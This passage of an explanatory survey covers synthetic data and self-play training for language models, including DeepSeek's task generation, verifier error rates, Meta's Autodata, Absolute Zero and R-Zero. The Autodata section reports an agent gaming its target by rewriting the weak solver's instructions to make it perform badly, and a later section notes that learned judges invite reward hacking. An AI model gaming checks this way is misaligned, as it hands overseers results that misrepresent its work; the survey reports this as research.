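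The team trained about 400 more models to find the best share of synthetic data. For encyclopedic rephrasing, it was around 30% at every size they tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% towards 30% as the models and data grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the researchers list no shares between 20% and 50% for this search.

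The researchers also checked whether word frequencies could explain the benefit of rephrasing. Common Crawl had the widest range of words and came closest to the test text, but it still performed worse than the mixtures, so rephrasing adds more than a closer match to the test. Synthetic text covers a slightly narrower range of words than web text, which is a reason to keep human text in the mixture.

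The human text in these experiments was unfiltered, so some of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages, which companies already do in other ways. A low loss on human text also does not guarantee high scores on tasks. Textbooks look worse in Kang's experiments than in DatologyAI's benchmark comparison, perhaps because loss penalises a model for predicting messy web pages badly even if it answers questions well. Each model trained on synthetic text only once, so the results cannot rule out model collapse over repeated rounds.

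### Problems with checked solutions

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company produced about 85,000 tasks for training agents by reinforcement learning. The largest group is 50,275 questions that require searching the web.

To make the questions, DeepSeek samples obscure people, places and things from web text. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 searches for information about each one and combines what it finds into a question and a reference answer. Other agents, with different instructions and versions of the model, then try to answer the question. A verifying agent searches the web and checks every answer several times. DeepSeek keeps a question only if the verifier finds the reference answer correct and all the other answers wrong. The remaining questions are hard for the model but have known answers.

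Another 24,667 tasks start from real software faults. DeepSeek collected millions of fault reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with the change a programmer made in response. An AI agent did the slow work of building a working copy of the software, and DeepSeek ran the software's tests before and after the programmer's change. It accepted the copy only if the change made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed.

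Both recipes depend on a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts and gets 30% of them right. If the verifier accepts 95% of the right attempts and 5% of the wrong ones, it keeps 2,850 right attempts and 350 wrong ones, so about 11% of the training data is wrong. On harder problems, where only 5% of attempts are right, the same verifier keeps 475 of each, and half the training data is wrong.

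In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then

share of kept data that is wrong = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| Attempts that are right | Wrong attempts accepted | Right attempts kept | Wrong attempts kept | Kept data that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |
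| 5% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 475 | 57 | 11% |

Hard problems therefore need a stricter verifier. When the model's success rate drops from 30% to 5%, the verifier has to accept wrong answers about an eighth as often to keep the data equally clean. A loop that moves on to harder problems as the model improves can fill its training data with errors even if its verifier is no worse than before.

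One way to make a verifier stricter is to ask it several times. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had Google's Gemma 3 models check their own answers to logic puzzles. They labelled an answer as right only if a large enough share of the repeated checks agreed, and discarded unclear cases. Raising the required share made the labels more accurate. After training on its own labels, the 4-billion-weight model rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, while the 1-billion-weight model rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%. We would expect this from the calculation, although the smaller model was probably a worse verifier as well.

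In later rounds with the 4-billion-weight model, requiring 70% or 80% agreement did no better than requiring 60%. A higher threshold leaves fewer examples, and repeated checks by one model cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Simulated tool-use tasks

Agents learn to use tools by practising with them, but letting a half-trained agent practise on real bookings or company records would be slow and risky, so developers build simulated environments. DeepSeek's recipe for V3.2 used a model to do most of the building, and produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

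The building agent starts with a kind of task, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collects information from the internet and stores it in a database, then writes the tools, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city. It then proposes a simple task and writes two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks the solution. The solving program can use only the tools and ordinary calculation, so a working solution proves that the tools are sufficient. The agent revises both programs until the solution passes, then makes the task harder and repeats, adding tools where necessary.

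One of the finished tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals must total less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a program can check a proposed plan almost instantly.

The same agent writes both programs in this recipe, so if it misunderstands the task, its solution can pass its check even though both are wrong. DeepSeek's last filter catches some other faults. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted each task 100 times, and DeepSeek kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once. This removes many impossible tasks, but only if the verifier is accurate. If a verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers and its errors were independent, an impossible task would still pass the filter more than 99% of the time.

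The surviving tasks were hard. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 62%. DeepSeek trained a version of V3.2 by reinforcement learning on these simulated tasks alone, and it improved on three benchmarks with tools it had not used in training. A model trained only on coding and web search did not improve on them.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a different way to build environments, using a system that needs only the name of a field, such as flight booking. The system draws a graph of the tools, linking two tools when one needs the other's output or has to run after it. Each task follows a path through this graph, so it cannot require a nonexistent tool or an impossible step. The project also uses a language model to simulate the tools in some tasks, so nobody has to program them.

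*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between environments written in code, which give reliable feedback, and environments simulated by a model, which can cover almost any situation but are less dependable. It finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less to measure whether environments are varied or realistic.

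One way to make synthetic tasks more realistic is to base them on real work. *Agent-R²* (2026) extracts descriptions of office tasks from web pages and finds real public files for them, whereas earlier projects had models invent the files. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek asked employees and partners to use its latest model in their daily work and send back the results. It then built tools that imitate the interfaces in those records and turned the model's failures into new tasks.

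DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding it for difficult tasks without serious faults. DeepSeek calls this ability "far from perfect" and rechecks old tasks whenever a new training run produces fresh attempts. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a cycle in which a research agent that has finished one round of training writes data with better reasoning and planning for the next round.

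### Autodata

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that, unlike a fixed recipe, adjusts each problem until it suits the model that will learn from it. A main agent directs four others. A challenger writes a question from a source document, along with a reference answer and a marking scheme. A weak solver and a strong solver attempt the question, and a judge grades their answers. The main agent reads the results, sends the challenger feedback on what went wrong and has it write a new version.

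The first experiment used more than 10,000 computer science papers as sources. Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, served as the main agent, challenger and judge. The solvers were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, one with 4 billion weights and one with 397 billion. Each attempted every question three times. The system accepted a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak solver averaged less than 50%, and the gap between them was at least 20 points.

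Ordinary prompting had produced questions that hardly separated the two solvers, which averaged 67.7% and 69.6%. On the accepted questions, which took an average of 6.6 rounds each, the solvers averaged 45.8% and 77.2%. 80% of failed rounds failed because the question was too easy. The challenger's first attempt usually asked for a general summary of the paper, and later attempts asked about particular steps in a method or argument. The system accepted 2,800 questions, of which 1,300 passed a final quality check.

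Legal questions had the opposite problem. Ordinary prompting produced questions so hard that the weak solver averaged 15.9% and often scored zero on nearly every attempt. The reinforcement learning method that Meta used, called GRPO, cannot learn much from such a question. It compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of the group

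If every attempt scores zero, every advantage is zero and the weights barely change. For the legal questions, Meta dropped the fixed thresholds and used the judge to determine whether a question would be useful for training. The weak solver's average rose to 28.3%, and its scores varied more between attempts.

Meta then trained the 4-billion-weight model on Autodata's questions and, separately, on the same number of questions from ordinary prompting. A third experiment used mathematics and physics problems.

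| Test | Before training | After ordinary synthetic data | After Autodata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, easier questions | 63.0% | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Computer science, harder questions | 36.6% | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Legal benchmark, graded by GPT-5 | 28.0% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| Hard part of the legal benchmark, graded by GPT-5 | 16.7% | 25.3% | 31.5% |
| Outside mathematics and physics benchmark | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

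On the legal benchmark, the small model also beat the untrained 397-billion-weight model, which scored 40.4%. This is the most persuasive result, because the benchmark came from outside Meta's system and GPT-5 had no part in writing the training questions. However, the benchmark was not completely separate, because the judge could see statistics on the solvers' benchmark performance when deciding which questions to accept. The computer science results are weaker evidence, since Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and graded both the training and the tests.

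The gain in mathematics and physics was small, and better reasoning explains only part of it. Before training, the model often reached the length limit without finishing its answer. On one set of test problems, about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the model now finished within the limit.

Autodata can also improve its own instructions. In one experiment, an outer loop picked a version of the instructions, studied its failures, had a coding agent revise it, and kept the revision only if it scored higher on validation papers. The loop kept 126 of 233 revisions, and the share of questions that separated the weak solver from the strong one rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One useful change told the challenger to reject any question that a solver could answer without reading the paper. Another removed penalties from the marking schemes because they often wrongly lowered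 the strong solver's score. Because the loop used validation scores to choose its revisions, 79.6% may be somewhat too high. The figure also measures only how many questions met the criteria, and Meta did not report whether a model learns more from them.

The main agent sometimes rewrote the weak solver's instructions to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap without improving the question, so Meta restricted what the agent could change. Some accepted questions also depended too heavily on particular numbers in a paper, which made them hard but not instructive.

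In these experiments, a much larger model wrote the questions from which the small one learned, so Autodata was not self-training in the strict sense. Kulikov and colleagues note that the weak and strong solvers could be the same model, with the strong one given more computing time or extra information. They also suggest training the challenger's weights along with the solver's, which would bring the system close to self-play. They do not recommend removing people from the process altogether, because training data strongly affects how capable and safe a model becomes.

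## Setting up self-play in which the model writes its own problems

In language-model self-play, unlike in Autodata's experiments, copies or roles of a single model write the problems and learn to solve them. The designers have to decide what counts as a right answer and how to reward the proposer for writing problems that teach the solver something. The best-documented system uses short Python programs because running a program shows what it returns.

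### One round of Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a system called Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model plays both proposer and solver. Each task consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns:

o = p(i)

The solver sees part of this triplet and has to work out the rest. In a deduction task, it predicts the output from the program and the input. In an abduction task, it finds an input that would produce a given output. In an induction task, it writes a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

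A round starts with the system prompting the model, as proposer, to write a particular kind of task that differs from six earlier tasks it is shown. At the very beginning, the only example is a function that returns its input unchanged, from which the model writes an initial stock of tasks. For deduction and abduction, the model writes a program and an input. One of its programs takes a list of numbers, multiplies the odd ones together and adds up the digits of the product. It then adds that sum to every even number in the list and subtracts it from every odd one. For the list 1, 2, 3, 5, the product is 15 and the digits add up to 6, so the list becomes −5, 8, −3, −1.

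An ordinary Python interpreter, called the executor, then runs the program. It accepts the task only if the program finishes without an error and returns something. The program must also avoid banned modules, such as those that start other processes or generate random numbers, and must give the same output when the executor runs it a second time. That output becomes the reference answer. The model therefore doesn't need to work out the answer to its own question, and it can't mislabel a task by getting its own program's output wrong. DeepSeek's environment builder had no such protection, because it wrote both the solution and the check.

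For induction, the proposer takes a program from the stock and writes new inputs for it, along with a short description. The executor computes the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also works on the hidden half, so a program that just lists the visible answers will fail.

The executor also marks the solver's work. In deduction, it compares the predicted output with the real one. In abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the right output, since several inputs may do so. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted answer earns −1. A proposal that fails the executor's checks also earns −1, while the reward for a valid proposal depends on how often the solver succeeds in eight attempts.

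The update then raises the probability of outputs that did better than average. Proposing and solving have different ranges of reward, and some kinds of task are harder than others, so Zhao and colleagues calculate a separate average for each of the six combinations of role and task type:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Both roles share the same weights, so what the model learns from solving also changes how it proposes. Every valid task is stored, whatever its reward, and can serve as an example in later rounds. The training runs lasted 500 steps, with 64 items for each of the six combinations at every step.

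### Rewarding the proposer

As with Meta's hardest legal questions, a problem teaches the solver almost nothing if every attempt earns the same score. Absolute Zero therefore gives the proposer no reward for problems that the solver always or never gets right. With s for the pass rate, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different formula. Their system, from Tencent, trains two separate copies of a model, a proposer called the Challenger and a Solver, on mathematics questions. The Challenger's basic reward is

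r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

which is highest when the Solver succeeds half the time and falls evenly on both sides. R-Zero normally uses ten attempts per question, but with eight attempts the two formulas compare as follows.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Pass rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

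Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once. Chance brings the two closer together. A very hard task will often produce no successes in eight attempts and earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the average reward is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸

Absolute Zero's average reward is highest, at 0.65, for tasks with a true pass rate of about 26%. A task with a true pass rate of 5% averages only 0.29. Absolute Zero therefore favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, while R-Zero favours tasks that it gets right about half the time.

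Huang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for R-Zero's choice. When a reward is either 0 or 1, its variance is s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. They cite work showing that this variance sets a lower bound on how far the current solver is from the best possible one. Because it is only a lower bound, it doesn't prove that the solver learns most from questions where s is exactly one half.

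A bigger difference is how the two systems measure success. R-Zero has no executor. It takes the Solver's most common answer as a pseudo-label and counts how many attempts match it. For example, the Solver might give the right answer once in eight attempts, the same wrong answer four times, and three other wrong answers once each. An executor would record a pass rate of one in eight, but R-Zero records four in eight, gives the Challenger the maximum reward, and then trains the Solver to repeat the wrong answer. R-Zero's count also can't fall to zero, because at least one attempt always matches the most common answer.

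A Challenger that finds one good question could keep earning rewards for small variations on it. R-Zero therefore groups questions with similar wording and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If 32 of the 128 questions in a batch are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the Solver's average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%.

Each round of R-Zero first trains the Challenger for five steps while the Solver stays fixed. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. This filter removes questions that are too easy or too hard, and many that are ambiguous, since unclear questions tend to produce scattered answers. The Solver then trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps while the Challenger stays fixed.

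Later work has adjusted this reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) samples answers from several versions of the solver and adds a reward for disagreement between them. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which applies R-Zero's framework to questions about images, calls uncertainty "an indirect and often unreliable proxy" for learning when to use a tool. A model may be unsure of an answer even when no tool would help.

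### What the two systems gained

Each Absolute Zero score below is the average of a coding score from three benchmarks and a mathematics score from six. Each R-Zero score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks, so the two systems' scores aren't comparable.

| System | Base model | Weights | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.7 |
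| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 40.2% | 50.4% | 10.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 40.1% | 53.3% | 13.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 39.8% | 46.8% | 7.0 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0% | 19.2% | 3.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 | 4 billion | 42.6% | 49.9% | 7.4 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 | 8 billion | 48.6% | 53.7% | 5.1 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker | 3 billion | 26.6% | 29.3% | 2.7 |
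| R-Zero | OctoThinker | 8 billion | 36.4% | 38.5% | 2.1 |

These gains come from each paper's detailed results. R-Zero's abstract reports gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, while its tables show 7.36 and 4.81.

Zhao and colleagues point out that their 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coder model scored 50.4%, beating the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points. That model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had learned from 57,000 problems that people had collected. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5, not from the coder version. When Absolute Zero also started from plain Qwen2.5, it scored 46.8%, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among models that started from the coder version, Absolute Zero was clearly ahead, since the best of the others scored 44.3%. On Llama-3.1, SimpleRL, which trains on existing mathematics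 problems, gained 4.5 points against Absolute Zero's 3.2. Self-play therefore did about as well as training on human problems, and which did better depended on the base model.

The 7-billion-weight coder model practised only on code, yet it gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in coding. Part of the improvement may be skill that the base model already had but rarely showed. Plain Qwen2.5 rose from 27.5% to 38.4% in mathematics with Absolute Zero, but Alibaba's own version, trained in the usual way to follow instructions, scored 37.0% without it.

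The researchers removed parts of Absolute Zero one at a time, which gives some idea of what produced the gain. When they prompted the proposer without training it, the plain 7-billion-weight model still reached 45.4%, so the proposer's reward added only 1.4 points. The score fell further, to 43.8%, when they removed the examples of earlier tasks, and to 43.3% when they trained on deduction alone. Variety seems to have mattered more than finely tuned difficulty.

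Training the proposer helped more in R-Zero. On the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, questions from an untrained Challenger raised the mathematics score from 42.6% to 45.0%, while questions from a trained Challenger raised it to 49.9%. One possible reason is that improving the questions depends more on training in R-Zero, because the Challenger gets the same instruction every time, to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and is given no earlier questions to avoid repeating.

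Huang and colleagues also tried a single model in both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.3%, against 49.1% for two separate models in the same comparison. In the first round, 63.4% of its pseudo-labels were right, against 71.0% with separate models. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Sharing weights is less risky in Absolute Zero because the executor supplies the answers.

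On the 4-billion-weight model, R-Zero did almost as well as training on human-labelled mathematics problems, which gave an average score of 50.6%. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems gave 2.35 points more than the labelled problems alone. But the model's scores fell after three rounds of R-Zero.

### Where the right answers come from

"Zero data" in these titles means that people supplied no training problems or answers. Absolute Zero still starts from a model trained on large amounts of human text and code. People also wrote the Python interpreter, chose the three kinds of task and designed the rewards. R-Zero doesn't use an interpreter, but people chose the subject, wrote the Challenger's instruction and supplied the base model. Other systems check answers in different ways, and each relies on people for something different.

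*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies the idea to real software instead of short programs. One model learns to plant bugs in a codebase and repair them, using the same tools for both. To plant a bug, it changes the code and proposes tests that define the fault. The system runs the code and tests to confirm that the bug exists and is reproducible. The model then tries to repair the code, and the system uses the tests to check the repair. When a repair fails, the system can use the failed attempt as a new, "higher-order" bug. The reward for planting a bug combines the validity check with the results of the repair attempts.

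According to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, this training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks for repairing existing software. People still supply the codebases and their dependencies, but they no longer have to supply bug reports or the commands that run the tests. DeepSeek needed a bug report and a programmer's fix for each repair task, whereas here the model can plant many bugs in one codebase. Planted bugs may not resemble the ones that programmers make by accident, so gains on real bugs are the important evidence.

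Documents can provide reference answers to questions that running code can't settle, such as those about history or geography. A proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. SPICE, a 2025 system that *G-Zero* (2026) cites, uses a collection of documents as its environment for self-play. People wrote the documents, so people still supply the facts, and any mistake in a passage can become a wrong reference answer. Unlike a majority vote among the model's own answers, documents also bring in information that the model lacks.

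*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses search instead. Its proposer and solver start from the same base model, and the proposer writes questions that take different numbers of steps to answer. To find the birthplace of a novel's author, for example, the solver first has to find the author. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it writes ones that take more steps. People no longer write the questions or answers, but they still supply the search tool and the material it searches. DeepSeek's search questions had a similar source, but DeepSeek filtered a fixed set, whereas *Dr. Zero* keeps training the proposer.

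Many useful tasks have no test to run and no document to consult. Huang and colleagues name creative writing and dialogue as tasks that R-Zero can't easily handle, because nothing clearly marks an answer as correct. Some newer systems try to extend self-play to such work, with a model's own judgement taking the place of an outside check:

- *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* treats a model's skill as its performance in a competitive game against itself. The experiments cover following instructions, mathematics and coding. They start from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so people's preferences had shaped the model before the game began.
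- *G-Zero* aims at open-ended generation, where many different answers can be good. People no longer need to provide a set of answers, but a model's sense of a good answer still goes back to the human text it learned from.
- *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver and develops all three together. This takes over the grading that people or a separate model would otherwise do, although the judge too inherits its first standards from earlier training.

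A judge makes self-play possible on almost any task, but it is also the easiest verifier to fool. Zhao and colleagues chose code partly because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. A fixed judge may fall behind as the solver improves. A judge that learns in the same loop can keep up, but nothing outside the loop will correct its standards if they drift.

### Pretraining without any human text

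All these systems start from a model that has already learned from human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) start from random weights to test whether a network that has never seen real data can still get better at predicting it. Two networks of the same design learn together. A generator writes programs, and a learner tries to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers can store text, pictures and sound as sequences of bytes.

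The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that could in principle carry out any calculation. Its language has eight basic instructions for moving along a strip of memory, changing numbers, repeating steps, and reading or printing bytes. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations. The program +[.++], for instance, adds 1 to an empty memory cell, then repeatedly prints the number and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Any string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops programs that go on too long. Programs can also read random bytes, so one program can produce many different sequences.

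In each round, the generator writes new programs, and the system adds altered copies of successful programs and some programs from earlier rounds. The machine runs them all. The learner then trains on the outputs for one step with next-token prediction, like an ordinary language model, and reinforcement learning updates the generator. A penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from random programs, among which short ones are the most likely.

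The generator's reward can't be a pass rate, because the learner is predicting sequences rather than solving problems. The researchers first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can print random bytes, which stay hard to predict forever and teach nothing. They settled on

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

where y is a program's output and ∇L(y) is the gradient, which describes how the learner's loss on that output would change with each weight. The term θ_past − θ_now is the difference between the learner's weights halfway back through training and its weights now, and P scales each weight in the way the training program does. The angle brackets measure how closely the two directions match.

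A sequence that the learner has already mastered produces almost no gradient, so it gets little reward. Random bytes also get little reward, because their gradients tend to point in unrelated directions. The highest rewards go to sequences that would still change the learner a lot, in the direction it has recently been changing. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several at small scale, so the reward reflects human judgement even though the training used no human text.

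By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci-like sequences, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, as well as geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these in 164 million randomly drawn programs, so random search would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find any one of them. They also trained fresh learners on programs from different stages of the generator's training. Learners did better on real text, audio and images when their data included programs from later stages, so the generator's material was improving too.

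The researchers then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, computer code and human DNA, without training it on any of them. The loss fell steadily as self-play used more computing power C, following the same kind of curve that Kang's team fitted, with computing in place of data:

L(C) = E + A/Cᵅ

where E and A are constants and α describes how quickly the loss falls towards E. For web text, α was 0.123, against 0.048 to 0.099 in published studies of ordinary pretraining. At 0.123, ten times as much computing removes about 25% of the loss above E. At the published values, it removes 10% to 20%.

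This doesn't mean that self-play predicts text better than ordinary pretraining, because E is different in each case. Cowsik and colleagues explain the difference by splitting what a model learns into two parts:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/D_cᵝ + C/D_uᵞ

Here N is the number of weights and C is now a constant. D_u is the amount of universal structure in the training data, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which occur in many kinds of sequence. D_c is the amount of contingent information, such as the spelling of English words or the capital of France. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so the third term never shrinks. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, and the smooth curves are consistent with it but don't prove it. In a university statement reported by Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), they stressed that the method can't teach a model facts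 about the real world.

The loss is still far above that of a useful language model. In a comparison of reward formulas, learners with one million weights reached 5.34 bits per byte on web text, which corresponds to giving the right byte a chance of about 1 in 40. Guessing every byte with equal probability gives 8 bits (1 in 256), and good language models need about one bit (1 in 2) or less. Those models are only a rough yardstick, because they are thousands of times larger. Cowsik and colleagues plot the gap between self-play and ordinary pretraining at equal size, using a model with 24.4 million weights, but don't give a number for it.

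The same comparison helps separate the effect of the reward from the rest of the method. On web text, learners trained on purely random programs had a loss of 7.75 bits. When the researchers kept the whole method but shuffled the rewards among the programs, the loss was 5.96. Most of the improvement over random programs on web text therefore didn't depend on rewarding the right programs. The reward mattered more on images, where the loss was 7.83 for random programs, 7.14 for shuffled rewards and 5.96 for the real reward.

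Cowsik and colleagues also compared self-play with text from randomly generated grammars, which people had designed to have the nested structure of language. The grammars gave better results on text and code, while self-play did much better on images, music, audio and speech. The grammars might therefore suit someone who only wants a better start for a language model, but self-play worked across more kinds of data without anyone specifying the kind of structure in advance.

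The learner also picked up some ability to infer a rule from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It was almost 100% accurate at reversing strings and looking up pairs in a list. On addition, it first guessed the most common byte values, then copied earlier numbers after a few examples. After about four examples it started to get the lower half of the binary digits right, and after about eight, the upper half too.

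The researchers never trained the weights on real web text or DNA, but they did use the loss on both to choose settings such as the learning rate. This could make the results on those two kinds of data look slightly better than they would in a fully blind test.

Self-play may be most practical as a first stage before ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained the 24.4-million-weight model on real data, once from random weights and once from the self-play weights. On recorded sounds, the self-play version finished learning after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, and on images after 421 million instead of 588 million. The difference in loss narrowed considerably by the end, so the main benefit was speed.

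These savings exclude the tokens used in self-play, for which the researchers allowed up to 34 billion, nearly 200 times the 176 million saved on recorded sounds. They argue that many later models can start from the same self-play weights, as the text, image and audio models did here. Even so, at this size it would take many such models for the savings to match the tokens used in self-play. All the experiments used models with fewer than 25 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of the largest Olmo 3, and Cowsik and colleagues say that larger models may need a more expressive programming language and a more efficient way to search for programs.

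## Checking whether the loop adds knowledge

The main objection to self-training is that a model cannot learn from itself what it does not already contain. If nothing in its weights indicates when a certain village built its church, training on its own answers will not teach it the date. The gains from Absolute Zero and R-Zero seem to contradict this, since people gave neither system any problems or answers.

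Information theory gives the objection an exact form. Let Y be a fact about the world, W the model's weights, and X any text that a program produces from those weights with the help of random numbers. Then

I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; W)

where I measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The text cannot reveal more about the church than the weights did. Rephrasing the answers, voting on them or having the model grade them is only further processing, so the limit still applies. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, accept this for self-play. When one model acts as proposer, solver and verifier, all three roles draw on the same weights and create no new information in this sense.

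The limit no longer applies once something outside the model takes part. Suppose the model guesses a four-digit code and a lock opens or stays shut. Each attempt provides information that was not in the weights. If a guess has a chance s of passing, one yes-or-no verdict supplies on average at most

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits. That is 1 bit when s is one half, about 0.29 bits when s is 5%, and nothing when the guess is certain to pass or certain to fail. A document usually supplies far more. To learn when the village built its church, reading one line of the parish records is much quicker than submitting guesses to a verifier.

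Computation can also help without adding any information about the world. Absolute Zero's Python interpreter adds no information in Shannon's sense, because a program and its input already determine the output. But Shannon's measure doesn't count the work needed to produce that output. The few pages of rules for chess determine the best move in every position, yet nobody can play well from the rules alone. AlphaZero used search to work out some of what the rules imply, then trained its network on the results.

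Some problems are also much easier to write than to solve. A model can multiply the primes 89 and 97 and ask for the factors of 8,633. Liu and colleagues attribute self-play's gains to this difference, because the proposer works in the easy direction and the solver has to learn the hard one. The objection therefore holds for facts about the world, but not for skills that follow from rules the model already has. Cowsik and colleagues drew a similar distinction between universal structure and contingent information.

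### When self-play should keep improving

To measure what a model could learn from its own data, Liu and colleagues use a quantity called epiplexity. They imagine describing a data set X as briefly as possible, using a model P that has to stay within a fixed budget of weights and computing:

minimise |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is what remains unpredictable given the model. Epiplexity is the value of the first term when the sum of the two is minimized. A million zeros have almost no epiplexity because a very short model predicts them perfectly, and a million coin flips have almost none because no model helps predict them. A collection of working programs has a lot. Epiplexity also depends on the compute budget, since a pattern that a large model can use may be indistinguishable from noise with a small one.

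In practice, the researchers train a model on the data and add up its prediction error on each token just before training on that token. They then subtract the fully trained model's total error on the same tokens. The difference is roughly how much the model had to learn.

They argue that self-play keeps improving only if this quantity rises from round to round, and that this requires three things. The proposer and verifier have to improve along with the solver, or the tasks become trivial for the solver. The model's capacity has to grow, through more weights or longer reasoning, to absorb more complex material. And the system has to look for new outside information relevant to what the solver currently gets wrong. A fixed library is not enough, because the loop eventually keeps training on the same material.

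Liu and colleagues argue for these conditions but don't prove them. They ran two small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. In the first, stronger proposers produced data with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more of it than deduction or abduction tasks. In the second, they repeated self-play for several rounds, and the learnable information fluctuated without rising steadily, while the solver got worse. This fits their diagnosis, but neither experiment tests whether a loop that meets all three conditions would keep improving. They caution that the measure is new and that some of the structure it counts may be useless for any task.

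*RemoteZero* (2026), which describes a self-training system for questions about images of the Earth, gives some support for the third condition. On fixed data, the system's test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and was levelling off by the end. When the researchers instead doubled the accumulated data at each version, accuracy kept rising. But access to outside information does not guarantee progress. *Dr. Zero* had a search tool throughout. Its second iteration gained 4.9% on one model size and 1.6% on the other, but further iterations soon brought little or nothing.

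### How far a model gets on its own labels

Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 models check their own answers to logic puzzles, and also measured how much worse a model does without true labels. The puzzles are about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what the islanders say. A program can generate these puzzles with known solutions and make them harder by adding islanders.

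The model trained on pairs of answers, one it had labeled right and one it had labeled wrong. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with correct labels. The table gives results for the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training | All test puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Own labels, one round on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 17.5% |
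| Own labels, three rounds on puzzles with 2–3 people | 44.1% | 19.7% |
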